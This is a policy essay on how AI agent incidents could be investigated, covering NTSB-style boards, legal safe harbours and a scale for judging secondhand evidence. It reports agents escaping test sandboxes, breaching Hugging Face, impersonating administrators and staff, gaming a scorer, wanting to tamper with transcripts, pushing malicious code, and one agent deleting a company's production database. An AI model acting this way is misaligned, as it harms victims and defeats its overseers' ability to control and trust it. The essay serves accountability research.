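Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. The body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could open an investigation only after clearly defined events, and the investigation would be limited to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

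The table sets this beside some other approaches, including powers that governments already have.

| Approach | Who chooses the investigators | Who pays | Who can compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's July framework, as carried out at OpenAI | The company and METR, by agreement | METR, apart from free credits | Nobody |
| Arnold and Llerena's federal body | The new agency | Taxpayers | The new agency |
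| Inquiry by Congress | Its committees | Taxpayers | The committees |
| State attorney general | The attorney general | State taxpayers | The attorney general |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, which can appoint outside experts | EU budget | The Commission, which can fine companies that refuse |

GovAI's recommendation to require independent investigation of serious incidents could fit several of these rows. A law that required only this might let the company choose and pay its own investigator, as companies do with their financial auditors. Lawmakers would also need to decide who appoints and funds the investigator.

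In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congress is well placed to do this because its committees can call executives from several companies and ask why the same kind of failure keeps happening. The committees are less suited to spending months reading transcripts, and their leadership can change after an election.

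State attorneys general can already demand evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident the same week METR published its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But an attorney general usually investigates whether a company broke the law, so the company's lawyers will want employees to say as little as possible. A state could create a safety board instead. California is the obvious candidate because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, though one state's board might struggle to get evidence from victims outside the state.

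The EU AI Office has the strongest existing powers over model developers. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it has already opened an investigation into OpenAI. But it is also the regulator, so if an incident happened because the EU's safety requirements were too weak, it would have to criticise its own work. Kahn also calls for an AI regulator that could investigate incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. That would be a great improvement on what the US has today, but it would recreate the conflict of interest that Congress removed from aviation in 1974.

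The same conflict can affect a body that tests models. UK AISI produced a valuable study of Mythos 5's attack, but the attack occurred during UK AISI's own tests, and UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in them. A separate investigator could have asked more freely whether allowing that access was a mistake.

American lawmakers may soon try again to create a review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties proposed one in November, after a series of technology outages. To avoid the old board's fate, the new one would need a basis in law, its own staff and the power to issue subpoenas.

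### How a party system might work for AI

If a board with those powers had investigated the Hugging Face attack, it could have named OpenAI, Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal as parties, along with the researchers who built ExploitGym and the company that makes Artifactory. Each would have contributed engineers to groups on containment, network activity and the models' behaviour, under leaders from the board. METR's staff could have led the group on the models' behaviour.

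Several of these parties would have had reason to challenge OpenAI's account. Hugging Face would have wanted to know why nobody warned it on 10 July, when its working credentials appeared on the agents' message board. The company that makes Artifactory might have asked why OpenAI kept using the product as a barrier after agents had got through it.

The board would have written the analysis without them. It could have covered the approval to restart the tests on 7 July and the training that rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, whether or not OpenAI wanted it to.

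### The case against a board

The most practical objection is that a board might not find enough qualified people. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, at salaries no ordinary government agency can match. Even the NTSB relies on parties to its investigations partly because it has too few investigators of its own.

But the board would not have to be large. METR's three investigators produced a useful report in a few weeks. In 2024 Congress authorised $738 million for the NTSB over five years, or about $340,000 a year for each of its roughly 430 employees. An AI board with 40 people could spend three times as much per employee and cost about $41 million a year.

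An AI incident board would also have to choose which incidents to investigate fully. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The NTSB initially plans to send its own staff to the scene in about 14% of its aviation cases. If an AI board fully investigated the same share of those 44 incidents, it would have about six cases.

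Secrecy is a harder problem, because investigators would see training methods that competitors want and perhaps instructions for breaking into other companies' systems. The NTSB routinely handles manufacturers' trade secrets, but a stolen checkpoint, unlike a stolen accident file, gives the thief a working product. The board could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did, and by sharing control of an encrypted checkpoint instead of taking a copy. A party system would also need limits, because OpenAI would reasonably object to showing a rival's engineers how it trains its models.

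A board with legal powers could be captured, meaning that its investigators come to favour the companies they investigate. Some would come from AI companies and hope to return. Banning staff from taking a job with a recently investigated company would help, but it would make recruitment harder. Investigators who work at a company's invitation also face this problem. METR was already weighing its relationship with OpenAI as it edited its report. The board, however, wouldn't depend on an invitation that the company could withdraw.

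Voluntary investigation is more fragile when there are few developers. The handful of companies that build the most capable models could each sign an agreement with METR instead of being subject to a permanent board, but if METR offended one of four major companies, it could lose access to a quarter of its field. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and that has not made voluntary crash investigations seem sensible.

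An investigation board also faces political resistance. Kahn cites a report that in September the US government was asking other countries to support principles that would discourage new AI regulatory bodies. A board that only investigates and recommends would not be a regulator in the usual sense, so its supporters could argue that it fits a light-touch policy. It might even suit companies better than simultaneous inquiries by Congress, the EU and several attorneys general.

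Finally, compulsion could make people less helpful. OpenAI's researchers took time to answer METR's questions during an unusually busy period, and METR found them forthcoming. If the same questions had come with a subpoena, the company might have had its lawyers review every answer first. The NTSB mostly avoids this by asking for cooperation and keeping its legal powers in reserve. That works only if engineers and their employers believe that being candid with investigators won't hurt them too much in court.

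## Confidentiality, liability and what outsiders can conclude

US law gives airlines and their engineers some reason to be candid with crash investigators by limiting how courts and regulators can use what people disclose, while the public still gets most of the facts. AI companies have no such arrangement. In 2026 each company decided how much to publish about its own incidents, and outsiders had to interpret very uneven evidence.

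### Aviation's bargain

Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code, people suing for damages over an accident may not use any part of the NTSB's report on it. The board's regulations interpret "report" to mean only the board's own report, which includes its finding of probable cause. Lawyers may therefore use the factual reports that individual investigators write. Investigators may also testify about the facts they found, but may not give opinions.

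Suppose passengers sue over the first section's example, in which an engineer found a scorched connector after an emergency landing. Their lawyers can use the photographs, laboratory measurements and maintenance records, and can find much of this in the NTSB's public docket. But they can't tell the jury that the board blamed a skipped maintenance step, so they need their own expert to reach that conclusion from the facts.

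Cockpit recordings get stricter protection than interviews. The NTSB may not release the audio, and it publishes a transcript of only the parts it considers relevant. A court can order further disclosure if someone couldn't otherwise get a fair trial, but it must then stop the extra material from spreading. The NTSB usually publishes its interviews, so a mechanic who skipped a step has less protection than the pilots.

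Pilots can also report their own mistakes. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and told their company, which warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

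NASA removes names from pilots' reports before sharing them. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. This protection covers only inadvertent violations that involved no accident or crime, and only if the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record, and an injured passenger can still sue.

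Airlines have a similar arrangement with the FAA itself. If an airline discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency finds out, stops it at once and puts a lasting fix in place, the FAA normally does not impose a fine.

### A safe harbour for AI developers

A company that honestly investigates its own agent's attack may produce evidence that the victim can use to sue it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to the customers suing it. A company can reduce this risk by letting lawyers control the investigation, or by asking the investigators to write less down. Both make it harder for anyone else to learn from the incident, which is the best argument for the safe harbours that GovAI wants policymakers to try.

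People harmed by an AI agent have good reason to object to keeping root-cause reports out of court. A company could admit to a regulator that ignoring an alert had led to an attack, and a small business harmed by that attack would still have to prove this without the report.

Under the aviation model, the alert, the time it arrived and the decision to dismiss it are facts that stay usable as evidence. A rule modelled on section 1154(b) would protect only the conclusion that dismissing the alert caused the attack. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* compares the summer's incidents and identifies "Who knew, and when?" as the question most likely to matter afterwards. A plaintiff can answer that question from logs and emails.

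But this reply depends on the victim's access to the facts. After a crash, the NTSB takes custody of the wreckage and publishes a docket. After an AI incident, the company has the transcripts, the alerts and the model, and no agency publishes any of them. The passengers' expert can examine the connector itself, but an expert trying to determine whether an agent made an honest mistake may have to rerun the model. A fair safe harbour would therefore let courts order supervised access to the checkpoint as well as copies of the logs.

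Legal protection should also be limited. Both FAA schemes protect people from the regulator's penalties without affecting victims' claims, and an AI version could do the same. Near misses are the natural place to start, since few people would have a claim to lose.

Safe harbour should also depend on prompt reporting. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May they began making some edits under an administrator's name, and one of their accounts copied his username but replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The episode became public in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. A safe harbour like the airlines' would have rewarded OpenAI only if it had reported the episode straight away.

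### What the companies published

OpenAI limited METR to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. That is a weaker reason for withholding evidence from the public than the one for cockpit audio, which the law protects largely for the sake of the people speaking.

METR handled the limit well. It put curly brackets around its paraphrases and angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of, so readers can tell an agent's words from METR's interpretation. Its redaction statement is also clever, because METR could have used it to warn readers of an important omission without revealing what was omitted, though it reported none.

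The statement covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR marked the cut, but the missing context might have helped readers work out where the behaviour came from.

Thirty excerpts can establish that something happened, but not how often. If METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts each contained 1,000 passages of reasoning, a kind of remark that appeared once in every 43,000 passages would be enough to supply all thirty. METR also gave overall figures, but these depend on definitions. It found that at least 20% of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with their transcripts, while some of its earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%. Readers would need the transcripts, not just thirty excerpts, to decide which definition was more sensible.

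OpenAI's own report has less of this raw material. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the 37-page report omits the prompt and all code, as well as the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. METR did describe the prompt, which told agents to use one specified vulnerability and stated that they would fail if they used anything else. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI had told them to attack other systems, but outsiders have to trust METR's description.

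Anthropic was much more open about Mythos 5's attack through PyPI, and published the transcript of the run. Forkast had reported that the company planned a "lightly redacted" version, so the transcript probably includes every step but not every word. Anthropic writes that the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. Readers can check this claim against the transcript. Organisations with access to Mythos 5 could also restart it from parts of the published text, though redactions and missing settings would make the reruns inexact. The transcript covers one of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents.

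Even a complete transcript may leave out what went wrong before the run began. In the Opus 4.7 case, the transcript could show that the model attacked the wrong company, but not how that company's name got into the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the contractor's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. Irregular says it typically checks its invented names for such matches.

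An account from the target has the opposite gap. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research group Epoch AI describes three events in October 2026 that involved Trajectory Labs and took place during an outside alignment evaluation. Agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Epoch AI is the right source for what reached its servers and what left them, while whoever ran the agents should have the prompts and transcripts. A reader needs those to find out whether someone had instructed the agents to impersonate people, or whether the agents thought the site was part of the test. The two sides' accounts are most useful where each side has checked the same request in its own records.

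Sometimes nobody involved in an incident has published anything. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) worked from traces that agents had left in a Portuguese web archive and on urlquery.net, a public service for scanning web addresses. They found failed hacking attempts against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national library and archive, but no case in which agents reached non-public information. They had little evidence about motives. Transluce, the research organisation that published the study, keeps a list called *Incident Investigations*, in which one entry has the note "Model and operator unknown". Without knowing either, nobody can tell whether an agent was misbehaving or obeying a reckless user.

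### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The accepted explanation of the OpenAI agents' motive changed within a month.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that an agent had reached systems tied to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym test. Axios inferred that the agent was still working on its assigned task after escaping. The next day, Willison (2026) wrote that the model had broken into Hugging Face to try to get the test's solutions. An entry in the AI Incident Database also records an allegation that the models accessed test solutions.

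| Date in 2026 | Account | Main evidence | What the agents wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Axios | One unnamed source | To continue the assigned task |
| 30 July | Willison | Companies' public statements | The solutions |
| 26 August | METR | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

The early explanation was a reasonable guess. On 9 July an agent noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and asked the other agents whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Downloading such files looks like stealing the answers, but the server log would look the same if the agents wanted something else from the files.

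The message board and transcripts mattered because they showed the order of events. Within an hour of the main board's first message on 8 July, one agent suggested a way to compute the secret flags that served as answers, and another later checked the method against a real flag. The agents didn't find working Hugging Face credentials until 10 July. By then they didn't need to steal the answers, but they still needed to get them past the scorer. One of the main coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might host the programs the agents were supposed to hack, which would have let the agents swap in easier ones. METR couldn't work out why some agents believed this.

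The correction affects which fix makes sense. If the agents had cheated to get the answers, OpenAI could have focused on hiding the answers. But the agents could already compute the flags, so removing the impossible tasks would have eliminated more of the reason to cheat than hiding the answers would.

METR's understanding changed as it got more data. Until its third visit, it thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of some large project, when it was actually the name of an agent. Anthropic also revised its first diagnosis, so the first explanation of any complicated incident is likely to change.

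A good finding can lose precision when someone retells it. Forlini reported METR's conclusion correctly but called the attack an "elaborate cover up". Many readers will take that to mean the agents were hiding from people rather than from a scorer.

### A scale for secondhand reports

Most people will learn about an AI incident from someone else's account. The scale below grades such accounts by the evidence behind them and shows how well that evidence can distinguish between a product bug, misuse, a capability error and misalignment. The scale is an original synthesis and not an established standard.

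| Grade | Evidence | Which explanations it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One party's story | None. It may establish that harm occurred |
| 2 | Developer's summary | It can identify a bug if the details are specific enough to check, but can't rule out the other three |
| 3 | Selected excerpts | Sometimes misalignment from capability error, in the quoted runs only, if the model wrote that it knew an action was forbidden |
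| 4 | Full transcript | Misuse from the rest, if every instruction is included. A bug from the rest, if the scaffold's or server's logs are available for comparison |
| 5 | Transcript with reruns | Often capability error from misalignment as well |
| 6 | Independent examination with access to the model | All four, as far as the evidence allows, with tests that the developer didn't choose |

The jump from grade 4 to grade 5 matters most, because a capability error and misalignment can look the same in a transcript.

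Investigators and their readers can have different grades of evidence. METR had nearly complete transcripts from OpenAI, which is grade 4, but couldn't rerun the main model. The public has thirty excerpts, which is grade 3, and the account of investigators who read much more. That account deserves considerable weight because METR explained its methods and admitted its gaps, but outsiders can't check it.

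Mythos 5's attack through PyPI is at grade 5 because Anthropic published the transcript and its own reruns. METR's investigation could raise it to grade 6. The model's other attack, during UK AISI's tests, is already close to grade 6. AISI's *Incident Report* came with a full technical report, and AISI's researchers later reran the model. Those researchers are independent of Anthropic, but not of the people who set up the test.

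Investigators with good access to AI models can still disagree about why the models behave as they do. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had both run experiments on the models, but disagreed on whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

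A high grade for one incident also tells us little about the others. In September, Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI* an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Only a tiny share of these have good public evidence, mostly those that companies chose to describe or that someone else discovered.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a Utah company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was running in Cursor, a coding program, and using the model Claude Opus 4.6. It sent one command to Railway, which hosted the database, and the deletion took about nine seconds. The next day, PocketOS's chief executive posted: "An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing."

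People online blamed the chief executive, Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, depending on whom they asked to have prevented it. The blogger mhsu2112, in *9 seconds*, who has worked as a financial regulator, tried something more useful and produced a prototype accident report in the style of the NTSB. It traces the loss to several weaknesses that existed before the agent acted:

- The agent could read a long-lived access token that gave it power over production systems.
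- Railway's programming interface deleted data immediately, although its dashboard and command-line tool had stricter safeguards.
- The backups that customers could see became inaccessible along with the database.
- PocketOS's latest backup elsewhere was about three months old.

Although this report looks like one from the NTSB, the evidence behind it was thin, consisting of posts by the chief executive and by Railway, plus public technical documentation. One of the two AI models that helped with the analysis, Claude Opus 4.7, came from the company whose older model had deleted the data. mhsu2112 rightly calls the findings provisional, since nobody could demand records or question the people involved.

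The public evidence is somewhere between grade 1 and grade 3 on the scale. It includes accounts from two parties rather than one, and a written confession, but the sources for the prototype report contain no full transcript.

The case for faults in the systems around the agent is good, because outsiders could check parts of it against Railway's documentation. As the prototype report points out, a person with the same token could have deleted the same data. That is reason enough to restrict tokens and keep separate backups, regardless of why the agent deleted the data.

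The available evidence doesn't explain why the agent sent the command. Misuse seems unlikely, since the prototype report found no coherent authorised task behind the deletion and the chief executive blamed the agent, but only the complete instructions could rule it out. The agent may have made a capability error by misidentifying the data as unimportant, or it may have been misaligned, recognising production data and deleting it anyway.

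The confession can't settle this because the model wrote it after the deletion, and Mythos 5's inconsistent answers to Anthropic's questions are a good reason to distrust such accounts. The model's reasoning just before the command would be much better evidence.

PocketOS or Cursor may still have that reasoning, and Railway should have a record of the command it received. Publishing both would raise the case to grade 4. Opus 4.6 was a commercial model, so as long as Anthropic keeps it available, outsiders could then rerun it from the point just before the deletion, with the database clearly labeled as production, and count how often it still sends the command.
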